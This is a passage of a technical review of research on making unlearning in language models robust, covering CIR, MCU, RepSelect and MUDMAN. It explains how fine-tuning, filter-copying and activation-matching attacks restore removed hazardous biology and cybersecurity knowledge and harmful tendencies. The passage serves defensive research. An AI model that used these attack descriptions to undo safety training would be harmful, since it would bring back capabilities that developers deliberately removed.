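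This assumption alone does not produce the formula. For a single linear layer, the exact kernel for inputs $a$ and $a'$ is $(a\cdot a')\,I$, and the dot product made recovery depend on variance in the regression. If a constant replaces the dot product, a training step on any text moves the activations for all texts by the same vector. With squared error, a displacement that all texts share then shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\kappa$ at every step, equally fast in every direction, while a displacement that differs between texts and averages zero does not shrink.

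Xiao and colleagues reintroduce variance through the output gradients. They assume that these gradients also vary most where the activations do during relearning. Deriving a relearning speed from this assumption requires the covariance of the gradients to equal the curvature of the loss, which determines how strongly the gradient pulls a displaced activation back. Their proof does not state this condition, but it holds approximately for the loss that language models train on when the model fits the data well. With this condition added, the formula follows for displacements that all texts share.

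An appendix to the same paper contains a better account. It models the curvature of a linear layer as the product of an input part and an output part. For an edit that connects input direction $i$ to output direction $j$, the remaining fraction after $T_r$ steps is approximately

$$\exp(-\eta\,\alpha_i\,\beta_j\,T_r)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the mean square of the relearning inputs along direction $i$, and $\beta_j$ is the mean square of the output gradients along direction $j$. The regression is the special case in which every $\beta_j$ is 1. If $\alpha$ falls to a tenth but $\beta$ is ten times larger, recovery is just as fast. A low-variance input direction is therefore slow to recover only if the model's predictions are not especially sensitive to the output direction it feeds.

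*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) provides some independent support for the product form. It reports that products of this kind closely match the covariance of unlearning gradients in Llama 3.2 1B, including those of NPO and RMU, and that scaling each weight separately captures almost none of this structure. Adam, the optimiser most people use to fine-tune language models, scales each weight separately, so the speeds derived for plain gradient descent may not apply exactly to training with Adam.

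### Slow to restore, or impossible to infer?

How quickly a direction recovers depends on the training algorithm. In the regression, an attacker could make every direction that occurs in the training data recover at the same rate by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $M$. The attacker could also remove the leading directions from the update and take larger steps in the rest, because the leading directions limit the safe step size.

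Sondej and colleagues tried the second strategy against their own method. The attacker removed the top 512 directions from its gradient and trained only on what remained, with steps up to ten times larger than usual. This raised the average probability of held-out correct answers from 2.0 to 2.7 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and about 16 per cent in the original model. Larger steps did not help, and the largest destroyed the model. Speed is probably not the whole explanation, because this attack was designed to overcome it.

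Xiao and colleagues offer another explanation, which concerns what the attacker's text can reveal. Let $s_k$ be the share of the variation along $v_k$ that texts on the same topic have in common. When an attacker trains on batches of $B$ texts, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the gradient along $v_k$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\,s_k}{1-s_k}}$$

With 16 texts, this is 12 if $s_k$ is 0.9 and 0.4 if $s_k$ is 0.01. Xiao and colleagues assume that $s_k$ is close to 1 for leading components and close to 0 for late ones, and conclude that fine-tuning on related text can't reliably restore late components for held-out facts, no matter how long it runs.

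The paper doesn't measure $s_k$, and its conclusion is too strong unless $s_k$ is exactly zero. Noise averages out over many batches, so about 900 fresh batches would raise the ratio from 0.4 to 12. An attacker with a few hundred sentences doesn't have that many batches, but one with a large library might.

Still, this argument gives a better reason to expect deep forgetting than the one about speed. If a direction carries information about only one fact, training on text about other facts can't restore that information, whatever optimiser the attacker uses. This protection doesn't require the direction to have low variance, and a low-variance direction that many facts share wouldn't provide it. An attacker who has the forgotten text can still train on it directly, in which case the speed of relearning matters again.

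### What RepSelect's proposition guarantees

According to Sondej and colleagues, a fine-tuning attacker works in the same leading directions as ordinary unlearning. These directions receive a disproportionate share of the attacker's update, but less than half of it. When the researchers simulated 50 steps of fine-tuning on forget data, 34 per cent of the update within the analysed components fell in the top 50. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share was between 17 and 27 per cent, depending on the layer.

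They also prove a proposition about a single linear layer. Let $G$ be the forget set's weight gradient, with singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_d$ that give its strength along $d$ perpendicular input directions. Suppose unlearning leaves the top $k$ of these directions untouched, and the attacker's update is a multiple of $G$. Then the fraction of the attacker's squared norm that falls in the directions unlearning did change is exactly

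$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}s_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i^2}$$

If the first few singular values dominate, $\epsilon_k$ is small and the attacker's update barely affects the edit. The simulated attacker placed 32 per cent of its analysed update in the top 50 of these input directions, so at least 68 per cent would overlap with an edit that avoided only those 50. *RepSelect* suppresses 512 directions by default, which should reduce the overlap, but Sondej and colleagues do not report the overlap for that setting.

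The calculation is correct, but its assumption about the attacker is doubtful. The attacker starts from the unlearned model, so the attacker's gradient depends on that model's errors. In the regression above, the gradient is $DM$. If the edit $D$ lies entirely in low-variance directions, so does the gradient, because the layer's other weights are already correct. The overlap is then 100 per cent for any $\epsilon_k$, although recovery is slow. A real language model also makes errors unrelated to unlearning, so its gradient will fall between this case and the one the calculation assumes.

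An attack could restore the forgotten behaviour even if it had zero overlap with the edit. In the four-fact layer, an attacker can cancel the effect of a common shift in the private weights by changing only the shared ones. The two changes are perpendicular, so by the proposition's measure the attack has reversed none of the edit, yet the old behaviour returns. Something similar can happen in real models. Sondej and Yang cite a 2024 study by Lo, Cohen and Barez in which models that had lost the neurons for a concept relearned it by repurposing other neurons with similar meanings.

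Sondej and colleagues extend the proposition to attackers who use LoRA. A LoRA update of width $r$ can occupy at most $r$ input directions, and they argue that training will align these with the leading ones, so that the overlap is zero if $r\le k$. Their own measurements do not fit this. Before unlearning, *RepSelect* trains a LoRA adapter, normally of width 8, on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour. In Llama 3.2 3B, a LoRA adapter placed only 13 to 16 per cent of its analysed update in the top 50 directions, which is barely more than an even spread would place there and far below the 100 per cent expected if the argument held.

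An update that avoids the top $k$ directions cannot affect inputs that lie entirely within them, so benign text should be little disrupted if nearly all of its variance is there. In layer 10, however, the top 400 forget-set components held only 27.8 per cent of the benign variance in Llama and 30.1 per cent in Qwen, which leaves about 70 per cent exposed to the edit. The low disruption that Sondej and colleagues measure must therefore have another cause. Perhaps the edit is small along each direction, or its output side matters less.

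### Is disruption what makes forgetting reversible?

Sondej and Yang reported a simpler pattern before either analysis of principal components. They unlearned WMDP facts in 50 runs and noted the model's accuracy when disruption began, that is, when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 per cent. They then continued unlearning and ran the same fine-tuning attack each time. The attack never restored accuracy above the noted level, so it could undo only the unlearning done after the disruption began.

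This fits the idea that damage to shared representations is the part that can be reversed. However, Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held in these runs, so the threshold needs testing on new runs. Later unlearning in a run also differs from earlier unlearning in other ways, such as how far the weights have already moved.

Later results show that disruption is neither necessary nor sufficient for forgetting to be easily reversed. When Sondej and colleagues allowed *RepSelect* more disruption, its forgetting became harder to reverse. The average probability of the correct answers after relearning was 7.7 per cent at their tightest limit on disruption and 0.5 per cent at the loosest, where the model's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.7 to 0.49. In the four-fact layer, by contrast, an edit can leave the retained fact intact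 and still be easy to reverse. Disruption may still be a useful warning sign for common methods.

A result from Xiao and colleagues raises a similar problem for the premises about components. They repeated their measurements on RMU and MLP breaking after adding Sondej and Yang's filter, which removes common directions from the activations and gradients before each update. The filter made the forgetting considerably more robust. With MLP breaking, accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions after the attack was 37.2 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent without the filter. Yet most of the change in activations was still in the leading components, and those components still recovered the most. If the location of the change determined how reversible the forgetting was, the filter should have shifted the change towards other components.

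The distinction between inputs and outputs may explain this. The filter controls which input directions an update uses, while Xiao and colleagues mainly measured changes in the outputs. An edit that responds only to rare inputs can still move the output along a common direction. Their product formula allows for this because it gives the input and output sides separate effects on recovery speed. A plot of output components alone cannot show which input directions an edit depends on.

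The argument may also apply less well to harmful tendencies than to facts. A fact about a virus comes up in few texts, so its representation is likely to be rare. Sondej and Yang point out that the representations behind tendencies such as deception or power-seeking are often common across training texts. Removing the common directions from an update could then protect the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

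## Methods that confine forgetting to low-variance directions

If damage to shared representations is both harmful and easy to repair, an unlearning method should avoid causing it. The first attempt by Sondej and Yang to do so worked on individual weights. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, compute two gradients for each weight. The unlearning gradient $g_u$ gives the change that makes the model worse on the forget set, and the retain gradient $g_r$ gives the change that makes it better on benign text. Their rule, called disruption masking, applies the unlearning gradient only where the two agree in sign:

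$$g_{\mathrm{masked}}=g_u\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,g_u\,g_r>0\,]$$

The last factor is 1 when the product of the two gradients is positive, and 0 when it is not.

One method changes a weight only if unlearning and retain training would move it in the same direction, which is true of about half the weights. A small enough step then cannot raise the loss on the retain text used to compute the retain gradient $g_r$. Using a running average of recent retain gradients extends this protection beyond a single batch.

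Besides applying this rule, MUDMAN keeps the size of the unlearning gradient constant and takes that gradient from a copy of the model trained on the forget set, as an attacker would train it. In tests on three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, MUDMAN did 40 per cent better than TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. Most of the improvement came from the masking. However, the comparison left out TAR's first stage for simplicity, and the tests did not measure held-out recovery.

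Masking individual weights was imprecise. Sondej and Yang computed the update that unlearns the capital of France and measured its effect on a paraphrase of the same fact, which it should affect, and on the capital of Spain, which it should not. They used the capital of Italy to decide what to mask. The unwanted effect was 33 per cent as large as the wanted one when they masked individual weights, and 5 per cent as large when they masked whole rows and columns of the weight matrix.

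Blocking whole rows and columns works better because a weight update is a sum of outer products. Each column corresponds to one number in the input activation and each row to one number in the output gradient, so the damage falls along whole rows and columns. But each number in an activation helps represent many unrelated things, so blocking it removes wanted changes along with unwanted ones. Sondej and Yang therefore switched from deleting entries to removing directions.

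### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters both halves of the outer product before multiplying them. It works on the MLP blocks and goes through the forget set repeatedly:

1. On the first pass, it records the input activations and output gradients at each layer it will edit, without changing any weights.
2. It computes the mean and the principal components of each collection.
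3. On the next pass, it removes the mean direction and the top 24 components from every activation, and the mean direction and the top 36 from every output gradient.
4. It multiplies the filtered vectors to get the weight update and applies it. It can also train on a batch of retain text at this point.
5. At the end of the pass, it recomputes the components, because they drift as the model changes.

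For an activation $a$, with $\hat m$ the mean activation scaled to length 1 and $v_i$ the components, the filter is

$$a'=a-(a\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m,\qquad a_{\mathrm{pure}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{24}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

In the four-fact layer, the inputs of the four forgotten facts share a 2 in the first position and differ only in their private parts, so their mean is 2 in the first position and ¼ in each of the four private positions. Removing the mean direction from the input of fact 3 leaves 0 in the shared position and subtracts ¼ from each of the four private positions.

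Suppose the developer now takes the same small step as before, with step size $\alpha$, to delete the four answers. The output for fact 3 loses $0.75\alpha$ of its answer, and the output for the retained fact does not change. If an attacker then fine-tunes the layer on facts 1 and 2, fact 3 loses another $0.22\alpha$ of its answer instead of recovering any. Without the filter, the output for the retained fact changed almost as much as the outputs for the forgotten ones, and the attack restored 71 per cent of what fact 3 had lost.

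Filtering can also remove too much. The four facts in the example differ along only three directions, and removing those as well would leave no update. A real layer has thousands of directions, and its texts share more than the mean. Sondej and Yang found that removing only the mean worked poorly, that removing the first few activation components was crucial, and that removing any number between 12 and 48 worked about equally well.

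CIR can filter the gradient of any unlearning loss. Losses that lower the probability of the right answer stopped the model from producing it, but the model could still pick it out of four choices. Losses that act on the network's internal activations removed both abilities. The loss that Sondej and Yang settled on, MLP Breaking, compares the current output $h$ of an MLP block with the output $h_o$ that the original model gave for the same token:

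$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\max(0,\;h\cdot h_o)}{\text{average of }\lVert h_o\rVert^2}$$

Training lowers the dot product only until the two outputs are perpendicular. An earlier method, Circuit Breakers, lowers the cosine between the current and original hidden states. A model can lower this cosine by adding a large random vector to its hidden states, which is disruptive and leaves the original content in place. Adding such a vector does not lower the dot product. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy after a relearning attack was 57.2 per cent with the Circuit Breakers loss, 43.7 per cent when Sondej and Yang added CIR, and 37.4 per cent when they also switched to MLP Breaking. All three runs edited layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3.1 8B.

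In the main test, CIR stopped as soon as the model's loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1 per cent. The limit for the baselines was 3 per cent, because none of them lowered accuracy by more than a point within the 0.1 per cent limit. The attacker then fine-tuned for 100 passes on facts that were not in the evaluation. CIR lowered post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

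These ratios are so large because the baselines barely lowered accuracy. The original model scores 64 per cent on the biology questions, so a drop 80 times smaller than CIR's is under one point. The evaluation was also small, using about 22 biology questions (a fifth of the 112), and the analysis of individual cybersecurity questions covers only 28. The better evidence for CIR comes from Xiao and colleagues, who had no part in developing it. In their runs with MLP Breaking and CIR, biology accuracy after the attack was 29.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

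CIR did less well on cybersecurity, but some of the knowledge that seemed to remain may have been the model guessing the longest option. The longest option was correct for 11 of the 21 questions on which the attack helped, and for one of the other seven. This is weak evidence because there were so few questions.

### Minor Component Unlearning

CIR leaves the loss alone and filters the gradient that comes from it. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), by Xiao and colleagues, changes the loss so that it no longer depends on the leading components. Before unlearning starts, it runs the forget set through the original model and computes the mean direction $v_0$ and the top $K-1$ principal components of the activations that the loss will use. It then defines a filter

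$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

and applies it inside the loss. For RMU, the quantity to minimise at each token becomes $\lVert \mathcal{P}_\perp(h)-c\,u\rVert^2$. For MLP Breaking, it is

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\mathcal{P}_\perp(h)\cdot\mathcal{P}_\perp(h_o)}{\lVert\mathcal{P}_\perp(h_o)\rVert^2}\right)$$

Training then proceeds as usual. Moving an activation along a leading component no longer changes the loss, so the gradient doesn't push activations in that direction. Xiao and colleagues use $K=32$ for WMDP's cybersecurity questions and a set of historical dates, and $K=8$ for WMDP's biology questions.

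The table gives their results for cybersecurity. All numbers are percentages, except for the last column, which is in percentage points. The attacker fine-tuned for 100 passes, and the accuracies are for held-out facts.

| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After relearning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 25.1 |
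| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 22.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 11.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 28.4 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 17.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 |

MCU barely helps on its own. With RMU, it reduces the gap by less than a point and does not reduce the damage to the model. The results on biology are similar. On the historical dates, MCU alone reduces RMU's gap more, from 31.4 to 24.1 points, but more than half of the forgotten accuracy still returns.

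A likely reason is that MCU restricts only one side of the weight update. It keeps the loss from pushing outputs along common directions, but the update still responds to common inputs, so it changes the outputs in the same way for benign text that shares those inputs. CIR filters the inputs as well, which would explain why the model keeps its general knowledge in the runs with CIR but loses some of it in the others.

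Adding MCU to CIR helps, but by less than the change in the gap between the scores after unlearning and after relearning. For MLP Breaking, this gap falls from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of the fall is due to the MCU model's higher score after unlearning. The score after relearning falls by 5.6 points. Xiao and colleagues checked this by comparing versions of the two models with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning. After relearning, accuracy was 38.9 per cent without MCU and 32.6 per cent with it. On biology, it was 29.6 per cent without MCU and 25.4 per cent with it.

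The benefit also appeared in other models. Adding MCU lowered post-attack accuracy on cybersecurity from 30.3 to 24.3 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and from 41.7 to 36.4 per cent in Qwen3 8B. However, sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights where small changes matter little, was a better addition to CIR on Llama's cybersecurity questions, with post-attack accuracy of 28.5 per cent against 31.6 for MCU. MCU did better on biology and on the dates.

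### RepSelect

CIR and MCU both delete a fixed number of directions and train for many steps. RepSelect damps the directions instead of deleting them, and makes a single change to the weights. Sondej and colleagues begin by bringing the unwanted behaviour out. A model may know how to be cruel without showing it on a given text, and a gradient computed at that moment would mostly concern whatever harmless thing the model was doing. The procedure is as follows:

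1. Attach a LoRA adapter to the MLP layers and train it for one pass on the forget set, so that the model displays the behaviour.
2. With the adapter still attached, go through the forget set once more and add up the gradients that would make its texts less likely, without applying them. Each layer ends up with one accumulated gradient $G$.
3. Remove the adapter.
4. Find the 512 strongest components of $G$ and damp them on the input side, then on the output side.
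5. Subtract the result, multiplied by a chosen strength, from the original weights.

Step 4 uses singular value decomposition, which writes the gradient as $G=\sum_i s_i\,u_i\otimes v_i$. The $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions, the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions, and the singular values $s_i$ give the strength of each pair, largest first. The damping formula for an input activation is

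$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{s_k}{s_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i,\qquad k=512$$

It multiplies the part of $a$ along each of the first 512 directions $v_i$ by $s_k/s_i$, with $k = 512$. The parts along the strongest directions shrink most, and those along the 512th and later directions don't change.

Because the components come from $G$ itself, each round of damping acts on the same strengths. Suppose the first component has strength 100 and the 512th has strength 1. Damping the input side divides each component by its own original strength, so all 512 end up at strength 1. Damping the output side divides by the same amounts again, which reduces the first component to 0.01. In general, a strength of $s_i$ becomes $s_k^2/s_i$. The component that would have dominated ordinary unlearning therefore becomes the weakest of the 512.

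Because the method takes a single step, a developer can store the filtered gradient and try it at several strengths without repeating the training. Sondej and colleagues chose a single step after noticing that longer runs caused more forgetting before the attack, but that this forgetting held up less well during it. A version with several passes gave no consistent improvement.

Leaving out the adapter made no difference on the WMDP questions, since the model gives those answers readily without it, but reduced the benefit by 14 to 66 per cent for the two harmful tendencies and for facts about famous people.

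Sondej and colleagues now recommend a different version from the one in their main experiments. It takes the singular values and directions from the gradient on the retain set, and it divides by $s_i^2$ instead of $s_i$. The reasoning starts from a trade-off. A small edit $\Delta W$ raises the forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ by about $\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_f,\Delta W\rangle$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The damage it does on retain text is approximately proportional to

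$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Delta W^\top\,\Sigma_g\,\Delta W\,\Sigma_a\right)$$

where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices of the activations and output gradients on the retain set. For a fixed amount of damage, the edit that raises the forget loss most is

$$\Delta W\;\propto\;\Sigma_g^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_f\,\Sigma_a^{-1}$$

This divides each direction by its variance on benign text, once on each side. The squared singular values of the retain gradient serve as estimates of those variances.

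In this version, a direction's variance on the forget set no longer matters by itself, and much of the edit will lie along directions with high variance on the forget set and little on benign text. This fits the overlap measurements better than the original rule does, because the leading forget-set components were also the ones that best distinguished forget text from benign text. With squared damping, taking the directions from the retain set gave better results than taking them from the forget set on both tendencies and on facts about famous people, in all three models. For Qwen 3.5 9B on the famous people, the probability of the right answer after the attack was 23.8 per cent with retain-set directions and 37.5 per cent with forget-set directions. On the WMDP questions, the two differed by less than a percentage point.

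### Moving the edit between components

Measurements show that ordinary unlearning acts on the same components that relearning restores, but they don't show whether acting on those components makes a difference. Removing or selecting particular components tests this.

Xiao and colleagues ran MLP Breaking with CIR and removed a different set of directions from the loss each time. They removed 32 directions for cybersecurity and eight for biology.

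| Directions removed | Cybersecurity, after relearning | Gap | Biology, after relearning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and leading components (MCU) | 31.6% | 5.7 | 26.4% | 3.6 |
| The next components in order | 36.9% | 17.4 | 29.3% | 6.7 |
| Random directions | 37.6% | 17.7 | 29.7% | 8.1 |

Removing the leading directions helped, and removing the others did about as well as removing none, which gave 37.2 and 29.7 per cent. The gaps again exaggerate the difference on cybersecurity, because MCU scored 25.9 per cent before the attack and the other two models scored under 20. The random directions are also a weak comparison, because 32 random directions out of 4,096 hold under 1 per cent of the variance on average, so removing them hardly changes the loss. The middle components are a fairer comparison, and the difference from them after relearning is 5.3 points on cybersecurity and 2.9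 on biology.

The biology difference is too small to rely on. The held-out fifth of that set contains about 29 questions, so one question changes accuracy by more than three percentage points. Other results on the same questions vary a good deal. Post-attack accuracy was 36.7 per cent with $K=2$, worse than CIR without MCU, and 24.3 per cent with $K=4$. Removing the principal components but not the mean gave 35.4 per cent.

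Sondej and colleagues tested the effect of location more directly by restricting the whole edit to a single band, on both the input and output sides, rather than removing some components and keeping thousands of others. Edits in the lower-variance bands made the model forget more, and the attack then reversed less of that forgetting.

The one exception was unlearning the endorsement of animal abuse in Qwen 3.5 9B. Edits in the high-variance bands produced more forgetting at first, but the attack reversed more of it, so a developer who looked only at the scores before the attack would have chosen the wrong band.

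Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the location of an edit itself affects whether it lasts, but they do not establish why. A low-variance edit could last because fine-tuning changes those directions slowly, or because text about other facts holds no information about those directions. Either explanation would produce the same results.

### RepSelect's results at a fixed level of disruption

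The widest comparison in this line of work covers all 15 pairings of three models and five forget sets. Sondej and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The forget sets were WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, facts about ten famous people, replies that go along with animal abuse, and sycophantic replies. They compared RepSelect with five other methods, including NPO and RMU, and held all six to the same limit on disruption.

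They measured how far each method lowered the probability of the unwanted answers after fine-tuning, compared with the original model after the same fine-tuning. In every pair, RepSelect's drop was 4 to 40 times as large as the best competitor's, with a median of 10. For Llama and biology, the original model gave the correct answers an average probability of 16.8 per cent per token after fine-tuning. NPO lowered that by 2 points, to 14.8, and RepSelect lowered it by 13 points, to 3.8. MMLU scores fell by at most half a point in the cases they checked.

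CIR's ratio looks impressive because it comes from dividing by a small drop, and the limit on disruption is strict enough to stop the other methods before they have done much. But when Sondej and colleagues allowed up to 30 times as much disruption, the other methods still left the probability above 11 per cent.

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate measures the depth of forgetting more fairly. Calculated from these probabilities instead of accuracies, it is 23 per cent (3.8/16.8) for RepSelect and 88 per cent for NPO. RepSelect, unlike NPO, has therefore made most of the biology answers hard to recover with this attack.

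The probability of a given answer is an indirect measure, since a model may avoid one wording and still convey the content. Sondej and colleagues therefore also let the Llama model write its own answers after the attack and measured the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in them. This was 28.3 per cent for the original model, 25.2 for NPO and 16.9 for RepSelect. Some overlap is inevitable, because answers contain common words and repeat words from the question, but there is no comparison with a model that was never trained on the material, so the score expected without the knowledge is unknown.

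### Quantization, benign text and worked examples

For Llama and biology, Sondej and colleagues also tried attacks that do not train on hazardous facts. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer.

| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
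| Rounding weights to 8 bits | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on benign biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on WikiText | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

Neither rounding nor fine-tuning on benign text noticeably restored the forgotten knowledge. The result for benign biology text is the most informative, because an ordinary user would fine-tune on such text and because benign text had restored forgotten knowledge in many earlier models.

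Worked examples in the prompt also restored little of what RepSelect had made the model forget. With five examples, the Llama model scored 0.001 on biology after RepSelect, compared with 0.517 for the original model and 0.148 for the best competing method. The advantage was much smaller on animal abuse, where RepSelect scored 0.013 and gradient difference, a simple version of gradient ascent with a retain term, scored 0.020.

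This test provides limited evidence about the depth of forgetting, for two reasons. Sondej and colleagues tuned the models for it separately, so the models that resisted the examples are not the ones that resisted fine-tuning. The biology score is also ambiguous, because the paper describes it as accuracy in one place and as the probability of the answer in another. If it is accuracy on four-choice questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 0.25. A score of 0.001 would then mean that the model had stopped answering in the expected form or was avoiding the right answer, which would require some knowledge of what that answer is.

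### Attackers who know the method

A developer who publishes a model's weights has to assume that attackers will find out how the unlearning was done. Both groups tried attacks designed using that knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues gave the attacker both the original model and the unlearned one. The attacker trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activations on four-fifths of the forget set. This completely reversed unlearning by gradient ascent, returning accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions to 58.6 per cent. CIR with MLP Breaking limited accuracy to 35.8 per cent, and adding MCU limited it to 28.7 per cent. A real attacker would have no reason to use this method, because anyone with the original model already has the knowledge, but it is a useful stress test because it targets exactly what the unlearning methods changed. Against both versions of CIR, the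 attack was slightly weaker than ordinary fine-tuning on cybersecurity and slightly stronger on biology.

Sondej and colleagues had an attacker copy RepSelect's own filter. The attacker worked out the leading directions from its own data and damped them in its updates, in order to concentrate on the directions that RepSelect had edited. This recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning:

| Model and target | No attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the filter |
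|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Qwen, biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Llama, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing the method gives an attacker no advantage, but their result supports only the narrower claim that copying the filter is a poor attack. An attacker that damps the strongest parts of its gradient loses most of its ability to learn, including the ability to cancel the edit through directions that RepSelect did not edit. The attack that removed the leading directions altogether did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, even with larger steps. Neither attack used more data or a different kind of optimiser, and Sondej and colleagues ask others to design further attacks.

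### Facts last better than tendencies

The same table shows that RepSelect is much less effective on a harmful tendency than on biology. After a fine-tuning attack with a few hundred examples, the unlearned models scored 0.178 and 0.183 for animal abuse, while the original models scored 0.156 and 0.128. The attack therefore left the unlearned models more inclined to endorse cruelty than the originals. On biology, the scores after the attack were still far below the original 0.160 and 0.067.

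The original models also become worse when an attacker trains them on cruelty, so RepSelect's effect should be measured against them. Measured this way, RepSelect still had some effect. Sondej and colleagues report a relative reduction of 13 per cent per token, or a recovery rate of about 87 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for Llama on biology. They argue that the reduction is larger than it seems because it applies to every token. Over a reply of 50 tokens, the probability of the whole reply falls to $0.87^{50}$, or about a thousandth, of what it was.

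The arithmetic is right, but it concerns one particular reply. At 0.156 per token, the original model already gave any specific 50-token reply a probability of around $10^{-40}$. Safety depends on the combined probability of all the replies that would endorse cruelty, which may hardly change when one wording becomes a thousand times less likely.

Part of the difference between the results for facts and tendencies comes from the test. When the facts are independent, most of what returns must have been in the model already. Cruelty is a pattern, and a model that had never seen any could learn it from 371 examples and apply it to new questions. Relearning cruelty therefore mixes recovery with ordinary learning, and separating the two requires a reference model that was never trained on cruelty. RepSelect may have removed more of the tendency than the scores indicate. For a developer who wants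 to publish the weights, though, this makes no practical difference, because a little training brings the behaviour back.

Earlier attempts also did worse at removing tendencies than skills or knowledge. In the MUDMAN experiments, Sondej and colleagues tried to remove cruelty and reported partial success. Practising on a copy of the model, which helped with skills and knowledge, did not help with cruelty.

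### Tuning, data and scale

The RepSelect experiments ran 30 trials of each method on each pair of model and forget set. Each trial included the relearning attack, and an automatic search looked for settings that minimized the score after the attack. The reported score is the average of the ten best trials. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the search and the final result used the same attack and the same evaluation questions. A developer can still reasonably attack a model before release and choose settings that withstand the attack.

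Sondej and colleagues used the same procedure for every method and repeated the comparison with the median trial instead of the best ten. RepSelect kept most of its advantage, and most of the other methods hardly unlearned anything. Tuning therefore does not account for the ranking, but it may account for some of the depth. Forgetting may be shallower under an attack that the developer did not tune against, which is what an attacker will use. Xiao and colleagues also chose $K$ by its effect on accuracy after relearning.

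The attacker in these tests had little data to train on. For biology it was 282 short sentences, three for each of 94 questions, and the other forget sets supplied between 250 and 447 examples. Training lasted for only ten passes, but Sondej and colleagues set the learning rate high enough for recovery to level off within that time. The tests of CIR and MCU on WMDP ran for 100 passes. More passes over the same sentences would probably recover little more. A much larger dataset might, but none of these experiments used one.

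The defender's task was also small, since the biology forget set covers 189 questions. Sondej and Yang had a language model restate each one in a few short sentences with no unnecessary words, and found that padding the sentences with harmless context made unlearning more disruptive. They expect that removing hazardous biology and computer security in full would take orders of magnitude more facts. Existing collections of such material are mostly benign text. Writing better ones would take experts a great deal of work, and publishing them would be dangerous.

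## Other routes to forgetting that lasts

Several research groups suspect that editing a trained model can only ever hide knowledge. If they are right, longer lists of hazardous facts will not help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) calls a capability extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it in its original training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that safeguards have failed partly because researchers add them only after that training. The case for this view rests on the poor record of existing methods and the much better results of the alternatives, and neither paper tries to prove that deep unlearning is impossible.

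### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

The most direct evidence for this view comes from an experiment in which unlearning was almost perfect, judged by the model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the language to be forgotten. As a reference that had never been trained on Korean, they trained an "oracle" model of the same design on only the English. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions matched the oracle's almost exactly in both languages.

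For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained another model to match the oracle, starting from random weights. They then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared each model's fastest result. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it, while the one that had started from random weights learned at about the oracle's pace. The same thing happened when the models had to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division.

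Training on outputs stops once they match the oracle's, and many different sets of weights give the same outputs. A model that knows Korean can therefore match the oracle by learning to suppress what it knows, while a model with random weights has nothing to suppress and finds no Korean to copy in the oracle's predictions. Suppression cancels the knowledge without removing it, much as an attacker could cancel an edit in the four-fact layer without reversing it. As a result, $\rho$ can be well below 1 even when the outputs match perfectly.

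Developers don't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model. They first unlearned the forget set with gradient difference, RMU, or MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible. They then distilled the result, training a student model with random weights to reproduce the unlearned teacher's predictions on unlabelled text from the original training data. With all three methods, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data.

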